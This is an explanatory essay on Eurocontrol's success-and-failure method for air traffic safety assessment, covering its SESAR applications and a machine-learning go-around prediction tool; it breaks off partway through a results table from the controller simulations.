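# Eurocontrol's success-and-failure safety assessment and its use for AI systems that claim to reduce risk

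## Why a safety assessment must count success as well as failure: the airbag example

Success-and-failure assessment is a method for judging whether a safety system leaves people safer overall. Engineers estimate how much existing danger the system removes when it works and how much new danger it adds when it fails, then compare the two. Eurocontrol, an intergovernmental organisation that supports air traffic management (ATM) across Europe, developed the method in the 2000s. ATM means the people, procedures and equipment that keep aircraft apart and traffic flowing.

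The findings usually go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. In *Safety Assessment*, slides for a Eurocontrol training workshop, the consultant Derek Fowler (2008) compared it to a legal case for the defence, except that the defence, here whoever wants to run the system, has the burden of proof. A safety case can meet that burden with good evidence and still cover only half of what matters, and for some years this was a real risk in European air traffic management.

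### A failure method without its other half

Eurocontrol's general guide to this work is the Safety Assessment Methodology, or SAM. A task force began drafting it in 1996, and the first complete version came out in 2004. Eurocontrol's *Air Navigation System Safety Assessment Methodology* (2006), the introduction to a later edition, sets out three steps. In the Functional Hazard Assessment, analysts list the hazards, judge how serious each would be and set a limit on how often it may occur. In the Preliminary System Safety Assessment, they check whether the proposed design can meet those limits. In the System Safety Assessment, they check whether the finished system meets them.

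In *2020 Foresight*, Fowler, Perrin and Pierce traced this emphasis on failure to two standards for civil aircraft. ARP 4754 takes engineers from the functions an aircraft needs, through design, to certification. ARP 4761 covers the safety analysis done alongside that work, in which analysts determine how parts of the design could fail and send new requirements back to the designers. ARP 4761 can deal with failure alone because ARP 4754 covers what the systems must do. Eurocontrol adapted SAM mainly from ARP 4761, but air traffic management had no equivalent of ARP 4754. The SAM manual names both standards as its original basis and mentions practices that Eurocontrol added later. Even so, in 2008 Fowler described its guidance on success as "very limited".

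Safety assessments similarly tended to leave people out. ARP 4754 excludes the flight crew from the "system" because aviation authorities approve flight operations separately. SAM's manual covers people and procedures as well as equipment, but according to Fowler and colleagues, most ATM assessments concentrated on equipment failure and treated human performance as an operational matter.

For a long time this did little harm. The equipment mainly gave information to controllers, who kept the aircraft apart, and most changes replaced one piece of equipment with another. Automation moves some of the controllers' work into the equipment. Once software helps decide which aircraft goes where, engineers have to assess how well it decides, which a reliability figure doesn't measure. The same problem can arise with a system that only supplies information, and *Success & Failure Approaches* (Fowler,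 2008) gives ADS-B as an example. Aircraft with ADS-B equipment broadcast their own positions, so controllers can use it where they have no radar. If they want to keep aircraft as little as three nautical miles apart, the positions must be accurate and recent enough for that spacing. An ADS-B system that gave poor positions would be dangerous in everyday use even if it never broke down.

It seems that an air traffic service could comply with ESARR 4, Eurocontrol's safety rule on risk assessment, using a method that offered little help in assessing success. The rule bound Eurocontrol's member states from April 2004, and EUROCONTROL's *Assessment of the EATM 'Air Navigation System Safety Assessment Methodology'* (2009) found that SAM met the rule's mandatory provisions. Fowler wanted a broader reading of ESARR 4, under which services would try to prevent as many accidents as possible as well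 as cause as few as possible.

Eurocontrol responded with a further guide, *Safety Assessment Made Easier*. Fowler (2008) gave two reasons for it. Users had asked for a clearer and more complete account of how to do an assessment, and Eurocontrol's own staff had realised that new concepts, including those of the European modernisation programme SESAR, needed a broader approach. The guide keeps SAM's three steps and widens each. According to *EUROCONTROL Safety Assessment Methodology (SAM)* (2025), an article on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary, analysts use the success approach to try to show that a system will be acceptably safe when nothing fails, and the failure approach to try to show that it will still be acceptably safe once they allow for infrequent failures.

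Much of the content was old. As Fowler acknowledged, engineers had long studied the functions and performance of ATM systems under the heading of operations, and the new step was to include that work in the risk assessment. The guide was also unfinished. In 2008 it covered the definition and design of a system, but Fowler (2008), in *Safety Assurance in the Safety Lifecycle*, marked implementation, transfer into service and operation as "not yet covered". A year later Pasquini and Scholte (2009), in *Good Practices for Safety Assessment in R&D Projects*, an EU-funded review, judged that traditional approaches were inadequate for changes on SESAR's scale and listed the "success side of a change" among the needs that SESAR had identified.

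### What a failure analysis makes of an airbag

The case for the broader approach is easiest to follow with the example of a car airbag, which Fowler used in his workshops and again with Perrin and Pierce. An airbag fails mainly by staying shut in a crash or by going off when there is no crash. A team that looked only at failure would start from these two hazards, set a maximum acceptable rate for each, and write reliability requirements to meet those rates.

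Even if the team does this perfectly, it won't know whether an airbag that opens on time protects anyone, because the bag might be too small, too slow or in the wrong place. An airbag that goes off on an empty road can also injure the driver, which can't happen in a car without one, so the analysis would wrongly show that fitting an airbag only adds risk. Fowler and colleagues call this conclusion irrational, and the error comes from the team's starting point.

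A better starting point is a head-on collision in a car that has no airbag. The people in the front seats run a high risk of death or serious injury. This is the pre-existing risk, meaning the risk that exists without the system. The team first uses the success approach to assess how much of this risk a working airbag removes and which properties (size, shape, location, strength, speed of deployment) determine the amount. It then uses the failure approach to assess system-generated risk, which is the risk that the airbag adds by failing, acting when it should not, or being open to misuse. The safety case needs evidence that a working airbag greatly reduces the risk from a collision and that the harm from its failures is small by comparison.

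A nuclear power station, unlike an airbag, exists to supply electricity. Fowler and colleagues write that, from a purely safety point of view, nobody cares whether the supply arrives, though this simplifies a little, since power cuts can hurt people too. The safety concern is that a fault inside the plant could release radiation. Failure analysis covers nearly everything of interest for a system like this, which only has to avoid causing harm. Airbags and air traffic management, by contrast, exist to reduce dangers that were already there. Aircraft could collide with each other or fly into the ground even without air traffic control.

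Fowler and colleagues add that the benefit and the harm depend on "entirely different properties" of the system. That is slightly too strong, because Fowler's own workshop answer lists the sensitivity of the trigger among both the properties that prevent injury and those that cause it. A more sensitive trigger will catch more crashes and will probably also go off more often by mistake, so designers cannot always deal with the benefit and the harm separately. They still have to start with the benefit because, as the article puts it, "we cannot define failure until we have fully defined success".

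### Four levels of risk

Fowler and colleagues put the argument on a single scale with four points.

- RP is the pre-existing risk.
- RM is the minimum risk, which would remain if the airbag never failed and nobody misused it. It is above zero because no airbag helps in every kind of accident.
- RA is the achieved risk, with the airbag fitted and its failures included.
- RT is the tolerable risk, the highest level that a regulator or other authority accepts. For European air traffic management as a whole, ESARR 4 put it at 1.55 accidents per 100 million flight hours.

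The rest of the calculation is subtraction. The figures below are invented, but they could represent deaths and serious injuries per some very large number of journeys. RP is 100, RM is 20, RA is 22 and RT is 30.

| Quantity | Formula | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of success | RP − RM | 80 |
| Cost of failure | RA − RM | 2 |
| Net risk reduction | RP − RA | 78 |
| Room left for failure | RT − RM | 10 |
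| Necessary risk reduction | RP − RT | 70 |

The risk attributed to failure includes crashes in which the airbag fails to deploy. The occupants are then no worse off than in a car without one, but RM is calculated as if the airbag always works, so every missed deployment adds to this risk. If one airbag in a hundred failed to deploy, that alone would account for 0.8 of the 2.

If the designers make the bag slightly too small and lose a tenth of the benefit, the benefit drops from 80 to 72 and RM rises to 28. Failure still adds 2, so the achieved risk, RA, is 30, exactly at the limit. If instead the airbag keeps its full benefit and the risk added by failure grows by a tenth, from 2 to 2.2, RA rises from 22 to 22.2. The same proportional change has forty times the effect on the success side because the benefit is forty times as large as the risk added by failure. Any system worth fitting should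 show some such imbalance, so a team that spends all its effort on reliability is working on the smaller quantity.

The amount of risk from failure that can be tolerated also depends on how much risk the airbag removes when it works. In the original example, the risk from failures could rise fivefold, from 2 to 10, before the total reached the tolerable limit. With the undersized bag, it could not rise at all. If RM exceeds RT, even a perfectly reliable airbag is inadequate. For example, an airbag that removed only 65 of the original 100 would leave a risk of 35 even if it never failed.

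This is why Fowler and colleagues criticize traditional risk classification schemes, the tables analysts use to look up how often a failure may occur. Many of these schemes start from RT and ignore RM. In the example, an analyst who allocated all of RT to failures would allow them to add 30 units to the 20 that remain anyway, for a total of 50.

Air traffic managers have split real targets this way. In January 2002 they halved the vertical distance between aircraft at high altitude over Europe, to 1,000 feet. Fowler reports that the target was at most 5 collisions per billion flight hours from loss of vertical separation. At most 2.5 of these could come from aircraft flying at slightly the wrong height, within the normal accuracy of their instruments. The rest were allowed for system failures, including human error. Fowler illustrates the scale with this case, using 5 for RT and 2.5 for RM.

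The last row of the table comes from IEC 61508, an international standard on functional safety used in the process, rail and automotive industries. The standard uses "necessary risk reduction" to mean the gap between the risk without a system and the tolerable risk. Fowler and colleagues thought IEC 61508 was a better foundation for air traffic management than ARP 4761. One of them, Ron Pierce, was secretary of the working group that maintained part of IEC 61508. They knew of no one who had applied it to air traffic management in the same way.

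### Systems that go wrong without breaking

To show that systems with a low failure rate and a high RM are common, Fowler and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents. By their account, unreliable software caused none of the disasters Leveson reviewed. In every case, the software did exactly what its designers intended, but what they intended was wrong for the circumstances.

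*The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, by Leveson, makes a more careful claim about five accidents of the late 1990s. In all five, the software did something wrong rather than stopping, and in "most cases" the components met their specifications. Mars Polar Lander is probably the clearest example, though investigators could only reconstruct its loss. Its landing legs gave a brief false touchdown signal as they unfolded. Engineers knew about this, but the software requirements did not mention it, so the software apparently took the signal for a landing and cut the engines 40 metres up. More reliable software would still have cut them. The loss of a Milstar satellite fits less well, because an engineer had mistakenly entered a wrong constant.

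Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, a larger and newer collection, supports the same conclusion. It sorts 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, nine in ten of them in aerospace. In 85% the software gave wrong output rather than stopping, and in 40% the problem was missing code, often because nobody had foreseen the situation. Prokop remarks that the software arguably ran exactly as programmed in all 55, but this is true even of code with a typing error. Both collections include only cases where software had gone wrong, so neither can show how often reliable software is unsafe. They do establish that it happens, and that rebooting or adding a backup computer may not help. On the first Ariane 5 rocket, the main and backup guidance computers ran the same software, met the same unexpected value and shut down as designed.

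Leveson also wants engineers to examine both success and failure. One of the faults on these projects was that specifications described normal behaviour well but rarely stated what the software must not do.

Air traffic management has its own example in the 2002 collision over Überlingen in southern Germany. Onboard collision-avoidance equipment instructed the crew of a DHL cargo aircraft to descend and the crew of a Russian airliner to climb. The controller, who did not know this, twice told the Russian crew to descend, and they did. Several things had already failed, including a ground-based conflict alert, and the controller was alone in the room. But on Fowler's reading, the onboard equipment worked correctly in the final stage, and the DHL pilot and the controller each did what they were supposed to do. Fowler left open whether the Russian crew had followed their procedures. The two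 layers of protection gave opposite instructions, and making either more reliable would not have changed that.

### When people rely on the airbag

People can also undo the benefit. Fowler and colleagues mention three possibilities, without measuring them: drivers may take more risks because they trust the airbag, occupants may stop wearing seat belts, and a small child may sit in the front seat with the airbag still active. Seating the child there is misuse, so it counts toward the risk from failure. An occupant without a belt gets less protection from a working airbag, which raises RM.

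Riskier driving is harder to account for. Fowler and colleagues treat it as an increase in the pre-existing risk, which makes sense but can mislead anyone who then calculates the net reduction. In the invented example, suppose the airbag always cuts the risk to 22% of what it would otherwise be. If confident drivers make the roads 50% more dangerous, the underlying risk rises from 100 to 150 and the achieved risk is 33, which is over the tolerable limit. An analyst who compared these same drivers with and without airbags would find a reduction of 117, much better than the original 78, although the people in the front seats are now less safe than before. The reduction should instead be measured from the risk of 100 that existed before anyone fitted an airbag, which gives 67. Even that figure covers only the people in the front seats, and not pedestrians, who also face the riskier driving but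 get no protection from the airbag.

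## How SESAR built the method into its safety arguments

Growth in air traffic raises the danger the safety system has to deal with. In the mid-2000s, the planners of SESAR, the Single European Sky ATM Research programme, expected to need 1.7 times the existing capacity by 2020. According to Fowler and colleagues, early safety work concluded that the risk per flight would have to fall to about a third for most types of accident. More reliable equipment would achieve little of this reduction, so the system would also need new functions and better performance from existing ones.

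Fowler and colleagues describe the threefold cut as the square of the traffic increase (1.7 × 1.7 = 2.89) but do not derive it. They probably reasoned that a collision involves two aircraft. A hundred aircraft form 4,950 possible pairs and 170 form 14,365, nearly three times as many. If the airspace stays the same size and ATM gets no better at keeping each pair apart, collisions per year should also rise nearly threefold.

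The extra collisions would be spread over 1.7 times as many flights, so each flight would be 1.7 times as risky as before. To bring the yearly total back to its old level, ATM would have to cut the risk per flight to about a third of what the old system would produce in the new traffic. That is only a 1.7-fold cut from the risk per flight before the growth. If the planners meant a third of that earlier risk, they were aiming for about 40% fewer accidents a year, which goes beyond the assessment's own target of no increase. The reasoning about pairs also doesn't apply to accidents that involve only one aircraft, such as flying into a mountain.

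A team at Eurocontrol's centre in Brétigny, near Paris, carried out the first safety assessment of the whole SESAR concept in 2008 and 2009. The team had to develop a method for the programme and apply it far enough to see whether the concept could be at least tolerably safe. SESAR consisted of more than 180 separate improvements by many organisations, so the team also wanted a common structure for all later assessments. *Success is not merely absence of failure* (Fowler, Perrin and Pierce, 2009) presents the theory, and their companion paper, *Safety assessment of the SESAR operational concept* (2009), describes its application.

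### Barriers that remove hazards and add them

The team modelled air traffic management (ATM) as a series of barriers, functions that stop some hazards from developing into accidents. A controller separating aircraft is one example. The model has three barriers, taken from the International Civil Aviation Organization's global ATM concept: planning traffic in advance, keeping aircraft separated in flight, and avoiding collisions at the last moment. The model derives from psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which barriers have holes like slices of cheese, and an accident happens when the holes in several barriers line up.

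Pre-existing hazards, such as two aircraft on conflicting paths, enter from outside. Each barrier removes a share of them but may add new ones by failing or acting wrongly. Fowler and colleagues place "Providence" behind the last barrier. This is their term for the usually high chance that two aircraft will miss each other even if nobody intervenes.

They turned this into a fault tree. An ordinary fault tree starts from an accident and works back through the failures that could combine to cause it, so it can only show how a system does harm. Theirs also has an input for the frequency of pre-existing hazards and a probability that each barrier succeeds. For each barrier, the calculation is:

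conflicts passed on = conflicts arriving × (1 − share stopped) + conflicts added

Here is an invented example that starts with 1,000 conflicts and leaves Providence out.

| Barrier | Arriving | Share stopped | Added | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance planning | 1,000 | 90% | 1 | 101 |
| Separation | 101 | 99% | 0.1 | 1.11 |
| Collision avoidance | 1.11 | 90% | 0.01 | 0.121 |

If the barriers added no conflicts, 0.1 would remain, so the conflicts they add account for 0.021 of the final 0.121. Planning adds one whole conflict, but this contributes only 0.001 because two more barriers follow. All of the 0.01 that collision avoidance adds remains in the final figure.

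A threefold reduction would lower the figure from 0.121 to about 0.04. Perfect reliability would lower it only to 0.1. Raising the share that separation stops from 99% to 99.8% would be enough, even without removing any failures. This example illustrates the planners' point about reliability, though the result depends on the numbers chosen.

The final figure is very sensitive to the success rate of the strongest barrier, separation. If separation stops 98% of conflicts instead of 99%, the figure almost doubles, to 0.222, while doubling all three "added" figures would only raise it to 0.142. Analysts therefore need a very accurate estimate of that success rate, but for a new concept they have no record to take it from. Fowler and colleagues proposed starting from the tolerable risk and using accident and incident data to make "informed judgements" about the success and failure rates each barrier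 would need. That is a reasonable way to set targets, but the data come from the old barriers and can't show whether the new ones will meet those targets.

Dependence between barriers is probably a worse problem. Suppose that, for one in every thousand conflicts that reach the separation barrier, bad position data disable both separation and collision avoidance. Measured separately, the barriers' success rates would barely change, to 98.9% and 89.9%. An analyst who used those figures and assumed the barriers were independent would predict 0.132 remaining conflicts, when the true number would be 0.222. A fault tree can include a shared cause like this, but only if somebody has thought of it. Barriers that work against each other, as the controller and the onboard equipment did at Überlingen, are even harder to represent.

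Eurocontrol's working version, the Integrated Risk Picture, used a much more detailed fault tree of the same kind. The SESAR team used this version instead of a traditional risk classification scheme. SESAR's later Accident Incident Model (AIM) follows the same general design, with one barrier-based fault tree for each type of air traffic accident. AIM divides the causes under each barrier into more specific ones, such as poor information about where an aircraft is going, so that analysts can link a proposed change to the part of the tree it should affect.

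### The five-part argument

The team needed more than a risk model to decide what evidence a project should collect, so it adapted a scheme by the software engineer Michael Jackson, which separates what people want to happen in the world from what a system must do to bring it about. Jackson's central rule is written P, S ⊢ R, which means that, given the properties P of the environment, a system that meets the specification S will satisfy the requirements R. If the environment changes, the demonstration no longer holds unless somebody changes the specification or the requirements to compensate. For example, a specification that is safe with 1.7 times the traffic may not be safe with twice the traffic.

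Two similar steps link the specification to the design and the design to the finished system. With two more for the period after construction, Fowler and colleagues arrived at five claims that a safety case has to support:

1. The specification makes the system safe in a stated environment.
2. The design satisfies the specification.
3. The implementation satisfies the design.
4. The transition from the old system to the new one will be safe.
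5. The system will be shown to operate safely throughout its life.

The claims determine the work. Analysts do an activity because some claim needs the evidence, and leave out activities that support none.

The design claim has to cover three sets of conditions. Normal conditions are those the system meets every day, and it must perform fully in them. Abnormal conditions are rare events outside the system, such as a sudden closure of airspace. Performance may drop a little during these events if they are so brief or infrequent that they add very little risk. Failure conditions arise inside the system. Fowler and colleagues remark that a traditional assessment would have covered only the failures and perhaps some of the abnormal conditions.

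The 2008–09 work covered only the first two claims and left the other three to whoever would build and run each part. SESAR still had to work out how to assess the staged introduction of 180 improvements, which was particularly difficult because neighbouring airspace might adopt them in a different order. One of the safety targets, a maximum risk per flight hour, was still marked "[tbd]" in the published account. The team also gave only general guidance on how rigorous the evidence should be, because they "did not feel" that they had the competence or legal authority to prescribe it.

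By 2011 Eurocontrol had applied a refined version of the method to military drones, new arrival routes, radio channel spacing and the distances that protect aircraft from each other's wake. Fowler and colleagues found that in every case they could learn a lot about a concept's safety before anyone designed the system. They acknowledge that this was "not a formal validation as such", but conclude that the approach is "well able" to meet SESAR's needs. Their experience supports the claim that projects of different sizes can get useful requirements from the method. It is much weaker evidence that the risk estimates are right, because checking them would require comparing predictions with what later happened in service. Accidents are too rare for a quick comparison, but near misses and lesser conflicts might be common enough.

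### From an initial assessment to SESAR's standard method

Much of the early material was a group effort, though it carries Fowler's name. Fowler lists nine members of the working group behind *Safety Assessment Made Easier*, including Fowler and Perrin. Fowler then led the initial SESAR assessment as a contractor to Eurocontrol, with a major contribution from Pierce.

SESAR's standard manual is the Safety Reference Material (SRM). The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the public-private partnership that runs the programme, traces the SRM to SESAR Project 16.06.01 in its *Final Project Report* (2016) on a sister project. Perrin was managing the safety work package with that number by about 2011, so the SRM is closely connected with the earlier work. It would be a guess, though, to say that Fowler wrote it.

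The sister project added guidance on resilience, here meaning the ability of people, working methods and technology to adjust and keep operations going as conditions vary. Its analysts asked experienced controllers and pilots how they handled such variation. They tried the guidance mainly on two concepts, including a remote control tower serving two quiet airports. The guidance goes somewhat further than the barrier model, which represents a controller mostly as a success rate.

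Eurocontrol's Innovation Hub has since released the Expanded Safety Reference Material (E-SRM), which extends the method to U-space, Europe's framework for managing drone traffic. Unmanned Airspace's *Eurocontrol publishes expanded safety reference material to address U-space and safety support* lists several possible uses, including SESAR projects and the assessments that EU law requires when air traffic services change their systems. The E-SRM is not mandatory for all of these. Unmanned Airspace reports elsewhere that Eurocontrol's guidance on drone airspace applies the E-SRM but allows any other approved method.

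The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reviewed the E-SRM and issued a letter on its advantages and limitations. According to Unmanned Airspace's summary, one limitation is that the assessment covers only the "pre-industrial and standardisation phase". Implementation and operation therefore still appear to need their own evidence, as they did in 2008.

### One safety criterion in practice

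The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 53B SPR-INTEROP/OSED for V3* (2023) shows the method applied in an actual project. The company Integra wrote the safety assessment, following the SRM. Solution 53B improves the tools that warn controllers when aircraft are going to come too close to each other. Aircraft send down their own predicted flight paths, along with wind and temperature readings, and the tools use these to make better predictions.

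Two controllers share each sector of airspace. The planning controller tries to resolve conflicts before aircraft enter it, and the executive controller deals with those that remain, called tactical conflicts. The first safety criterion, which Integra took from AIM's fault tree for mid-air collisions, allows no increase in tactical conflicts caused by poor information, late detection or poor handling, "taking into consideration increase in traffic". This could mean that the total number must not rise, or only that the rate per flight must not. The project aimed to keep safety at the same level and use the better tools to handle more traffic.

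On the success side, this criterion leads to requirement SRS-001, under which the tool must use the improved predictions to identify pairs of aircraft that will come into conflict as they enter or leave the sector. At the design level, the tool is required to detect real conflicts more accurately and give fewer false warnings than the current tool.

On the failure side it leads to SRS-104. The executive controller must not misjudge a flight's planned path, and so let a tactical conflict develop, more than 3.33 × 10⁻⁴ times per flight hour, or about once in 3,000 hours. Integra calculated the limit like this:

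0.01 ÷ (100 × 0.3) = 0.000333

The 0.01 is the tolerable frequency for outcomes of this severity, and the 100 is a preset number of hazards that share that frequency. The 0.3 reflects a judgement that the hazard would weaken the next barrier without breaking it. A value of 1, for a broken barrier, would have made the limit more than three times as strict. The 0.3 could reasonably have been 0.2 or 0.5, so the result is less precise than its three figures suggest.

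The limit on tool failures caused by corrupted data from aircraft is also 3.33 × 10⁻⁴. Based on an industry standard, Integra assumed that such data would be corrupt at a rate of 10⁻³. If that rate is also per flight hour, the system has to catch or tolerate at least two in three corruptions. The design checks incoming data and returns to the old prediction method when the data are bad. These safeguards matter because the tool gets its benefit by using better predictions to narrow its safety margins, and narrower margins make it easier to miss a conflict when the data are wrong.

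Licensed controllers tried the tools in simulations. Two exercises found no increase in tactical conflicts left over from planning, and two found no increase in cases where aircraft were about to come too close. No exercise tested the criterion that controllers should not themselves create more tactical conflicts. In one exercise, the controllers did not always use the new data and thought the alerts did not help them, partly because of problems with the simulation. In another, feedback on en-route traffic suggested that controllers' performance would probably get worse in the longer term because they would rely too much on automation. Integra still counted that exercise among those showing no harm to human performance that affected safety. This may be fair for the days of the simulation, but it does not address the longer-term concern.

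The failure side was tested even less. The exercises were not designed to test degraded equipment, although the aircraft data was accidentally lost in one of them and the tools switched back as intended. Integra accepts that only predictive analysis can show whether the numerical failure limits are achievable. The SESAR Joint Undertaking report concludes that the improved tools maintain the level of safety. The simulations support this for the situations they covered, but not for controller-induced conflicts or for years of routine use.

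### A systems-theoretic alternative

Leveson's work on spacecraft accidents had helped Fowler and colleagues argue for studying success. In *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts*, Fleming and Leveson (2015) go further and treat safety as a problem of control. In their account, accidents happen when nobody adequately controls failures, outside disturbances or unsafe interactions between parts that may all be working. They object to techniques that reduce accidents to a "linear chain of events" and cite an earlier book by Reason, whose work the barrier model draws on.

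Their method, STECA, is for concepts that exist only as a written description. Analysts draw the control loops the description implies, showing who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. They then look for missing or conflicting responsibilities, controllers who lack the means or information to do their job, and several controllers giving inconsistent instructions.

Fleming and Leveson applied it to the American plan for trajectory-based operations, in which each aircraft follows an agreed path through space and time. SESAR has an equivalent. They noticed that the plan required controllers both to keep aircraft apart and to keep them on their agreed paths. A controller who sends a straying aircraft back to its path may send it towards another aircraft. They therefore required that separation take priority in every procedure, algorithm and display. They also found that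 an airline's dispatchers and air traffic control could negotiate with the same aircraft at the same time, and proposed a rule against this.

An earlier official hazard analysis of the same plan had listed causes such as "human error", which are of very little use to a designer. STECA did much better in this comparison, but its own developers ran the comparison and chose the examples. They did not compare STECA with Eurocontrol's method, whose success approach might have found some of the same problems.

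Eurocontrol does not seem to have published a reply. The closest thing is a warning by Fowler and colleagues, some years earlier, that tracing each requirement back to the specification is not enough, because a design may be incoherent as a whole or have failures that only appear when its parts are combined. They wanted analysts to look for these problems with simulations and worked-through scenarios. STECA searches more systematically and could well supply scenarios that a barrier model would otherwise miss, but it doesn't estimate how often they would occur. Fleming and Leveson could show that the controller's two duties might conflict, but not whether trajectory-based operations would prevent more collisions than they caused.

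## A machine-learning tool for air traffic controllers: the SafeOPS project

SafeOPS, a SESAR research project, used AIM's fault trees to assess a machine-learning tool when only a prototype existed. The Technical University of Munich coordinated the work, and the partners included the German air traffic service DFS and the airlines Iberia and Pegasus. The tool forecasts go-arounds, in which pilots abandon a landing, climb away, and either try again or divert to another airport.

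Go-arounds are a normal safety measure, and pilots probably use them too little. *D3.1 Risk framework* (Humm and Abate, 2021) cites a Flight Safety Foundation study in which crews broke off only 5–10% of unstable approaches. In the rest, crews continued to land, with a higher risk of running off the runway. At the two airports SafeOPS studied, about 3 approaches in 1,000 ended in a go-around.

### How an abandoned landing creates a conflict

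Busy airports often use one runway for both landings and take-offs. The controller fits a departure between two arrivals, which may be only five nautical miles apart. If the second arrival then goes around, it is already flying fast and close behind the aircraft that has just taken off. At some airports, the standard routes for departures and go-arounds also conflict, because terrain or noise rules leave no room to keep them apart.

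The controller may learn of a go-around late. Pilots prioritise flying the aircraft, then navigating, then talking, so tens of seconds can pass before they report it. The controller then has to turn one or both aircraft, keep smaller aircraft out of the turbulent wake of larger ones, and coordinate with colleagues. An earlier warning would let the controller keep the departing aircraft on the ground or prepare instructions.

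To provide that warning, the project's engineers trained a model on nearly two years of aircraft data and weather reports, covering about 605,000 approaches and 1,883 go-arounds. The model assesses each arriving aircraft at set distances from the runway. A label would appear beside the aircraft on the controller's radar screen only if a go-around seemed likely enough.

### Adding the tool to the fault trees

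Humm and Abate compared AIM with several other risk models, including STAMP, the systems-theoretic accident model behind Fleming and Leveson's STECA. None had elements designed for machine learning. According to *SafeOPS Final Project Results Report* (Beller, Abate and colleagues, 2023), the deciding criterion was whether a model could assess a change to an existing system. AIM could, and it already covered human error and the hazards of go-arounds. The team could therefore keep the existing fault trees and change only the parts the tool would affect.

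In *D3.2 Integrated risk framework*, Abate and Humm (2022) first listed a tower controller's tasks during a go-around: keep the runway clear, keep aircraft apart, keep them out of each other's wakes, and avoid directing them towards the ground. They matched each task to a barrier in one of AIM's trees, then looked for events under that barrier that a go-around forecast would make more or less likely. They treated the go-around as a protective measure, so a correct forecast of one did not count as a forecast of danger.

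In the runway-collision tree, the SafeOPS team added "misleading go-around prediction" to the ways a controller can end up with inadequate information. They also separated controller misjudgements caused by a prediction from all others. For example, a controller who expects a go-around because of a prediction might let another aircraft cross the runway, and the arriving aircraft might then land. Controllers thought this very unlikely, because they are trained never to base control on an assumption. Controllers also expected the tool to give them slightly better awareness of the traffic and a little more time to monitor the runway.

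Where any one of several causes can defeat a barrier, a tool that adds a new cause raises the calculated risk unless it makes the existing causes sufficiently less likely. In an invented example, two existing causes each have a chance of 1 in 1,000, and the tool adds a third with a chance of 1 in 10,000. The tool then has to make the existing causes about 5% less likely to offset the third. A full calculation would have to establish whether the tool achieves the reduction needed.

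In the mid-air collision tree, Abate and Humm marked existing events that extra time should make less likely, such as failing to notice a conflict soon enough or giving the pilots a wrong instruction. They did not need to add any events. A false warning would leave the controller with an unnecessary backup plan, but Abate and Humm did not expect this to harm separation.

The changes to the wake-turbulence tree were similar. With a warning, a controller could hold back a heavy aircraft instead of ordering a smaller one to turn steeply away from its wake. In the tree for flight into terrain, extra time should reduce mistakes when a controller directs an aircraft near hills. The controllers rated this benefit as minor or nil, and neither of their airports had dangerous terrain nearby.

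AIM had no suitable tree for one further hazard, so Abate and Humm drew one. A controller might react to a warning by cancelling the take-off of an aircraft already speeding down the runway, and the aircraft could then run off the end. The controllers said they would almost never do this, since two aircraft in the air are easier to manage than an aborted take-off.

### Who judged the effects

SafeOPS did not put probabilities into the revised trees, so it never calculated a net risk reduction. The assessment relied on controllers' opinions. Four or five controllers (the report gives both numbers) discussed the trees in two workshops, and two others answered a validation questionnaire. Abate and Humm concluded that the unwanted effects were "highly unlikely and much smaller than the expected benefits".

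The questionnaire only modestly supports this. On a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7, the two controllers rated the chance of being misled about the runway at 1 and 2. They mostly expected minor or moderate benefits. The conclusion therefore depends more on the belief that the new hazards would hardly ever occur than on large benefits.

The two also disagreed about whether the tool would give them more time, which was supposed to be one of its main benefits. One expected to have slightly less time for every task. Abate and Humm suggest that watching the predictions and planning for them would take time, and they note that other controllers gave a different opinion.

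The other respondent expected to give non-standard instructions a little more often, which could lead to misunderstandings. This controller also wondered whether telling pilots in advance what to do in a go-around might influence their decision to make one. The forecast could plausibly affect the outcome it predicts in this way, but the revised trees do not appear to include this effect.

### Few false warnings, many missed go-arounds

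Controllers told the project team that they had little time to interpret a probability and wanted warnings they could treat as almost certain. The engineers therefore set a high threshold, aiming for a precision of about 90% (nine in ten warnings correct) and accepting a recall of about 20% (only one go-around in five warned of).

For example, in 10,000 approaches with 30 go-arounds, the tool would catch 6 go-arounds and miss 24. At 90% precision, controllers would see about 0.7 false warnings on average alongside the 6 correct ones.

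If all go-arounds were equally dangerous, the tool could remove only a fifth of the risk, even if every warning removed all the danger from a go-around. The rest would remain even when the software worked as designed, like the minimum risk in the airbag example.

The absence of a warning gives a controller almost no reason to be more confident that an aircraft will land. In the example, the chance of a go-around is 30 in 10,000 before the tool assesses an aircraft and still about 24 in 10,000 if no warning appears. A controller who assumed that an aircraft without a warning would land might not prepare a backup plan. If warnings removed all the danger from the 6 go-arounds they caught, the benefit would disappear once the other 24 became 25% more dangerous. If warnings removed only half the danger, a 12.5% increase would cancel the benefit.

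All five controllers whom Abate and Humm asked said they would still prepare for an unexpected go-around. This is believable for a tool that misses four go-arounds for every one it catches, because controllers would keep seeing it miss. Abate and Humm thought misplaced reassurance could become a risk if recall improved. A better model would therefore bring larger benefits but probably also more over-reliance, which also worried people in the Solution 53B trials.

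The actual accuracy depended on the distance at which the model made its prediction. Beller, Kurth and colleagues (2022), in *Impact Evaluation of the Developed Decision Support Concept*, give these results for recorded flights:

| Distance from runway (nautical miles) | Munich: recall | Munich: precision | Second airport: recall | Second airport: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | 88% | 40% | 88% |
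| 4 | 21% | 87% | 25% | 91% |
| 6 | 8% | 91% | 21% | 78% |
| 8 | 5% | 70% | 15% | 90% |

The usual summary of 90% precision and 20% recall best fits the predictions at four miles. Some of the other figures are quite uncertain. The Munich percentages match a test on 129 go-arounds, a fifth of the 646 in the data. If the test was that size, the 91% precision at six miles comes from 10 correct warnings out of 11, and the true precision could plausibly be 75%.

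### Simulations with controllers

In 2022, the team ran simulations with five controllers to find out what they would do with a warning. Each controller watched a simulated radar screen and gave instructions to an operator, who steered two simulated aircraft. In *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support*, Beller, Özer and colleagues describe a busy runway in poor visibility, with a departure between two arrivals and conflicting routes. The second arrival began a go-around 0.9 nautical miles before the runway.

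In these conditions, aircraft must be at least 300 metres apart vertically or three nautical miles apart horizontally. The results for correct warnings were:

| Warning | Smallest height difference when within 3 nautical miles | Closest distance | Controller's instructions and coordination |
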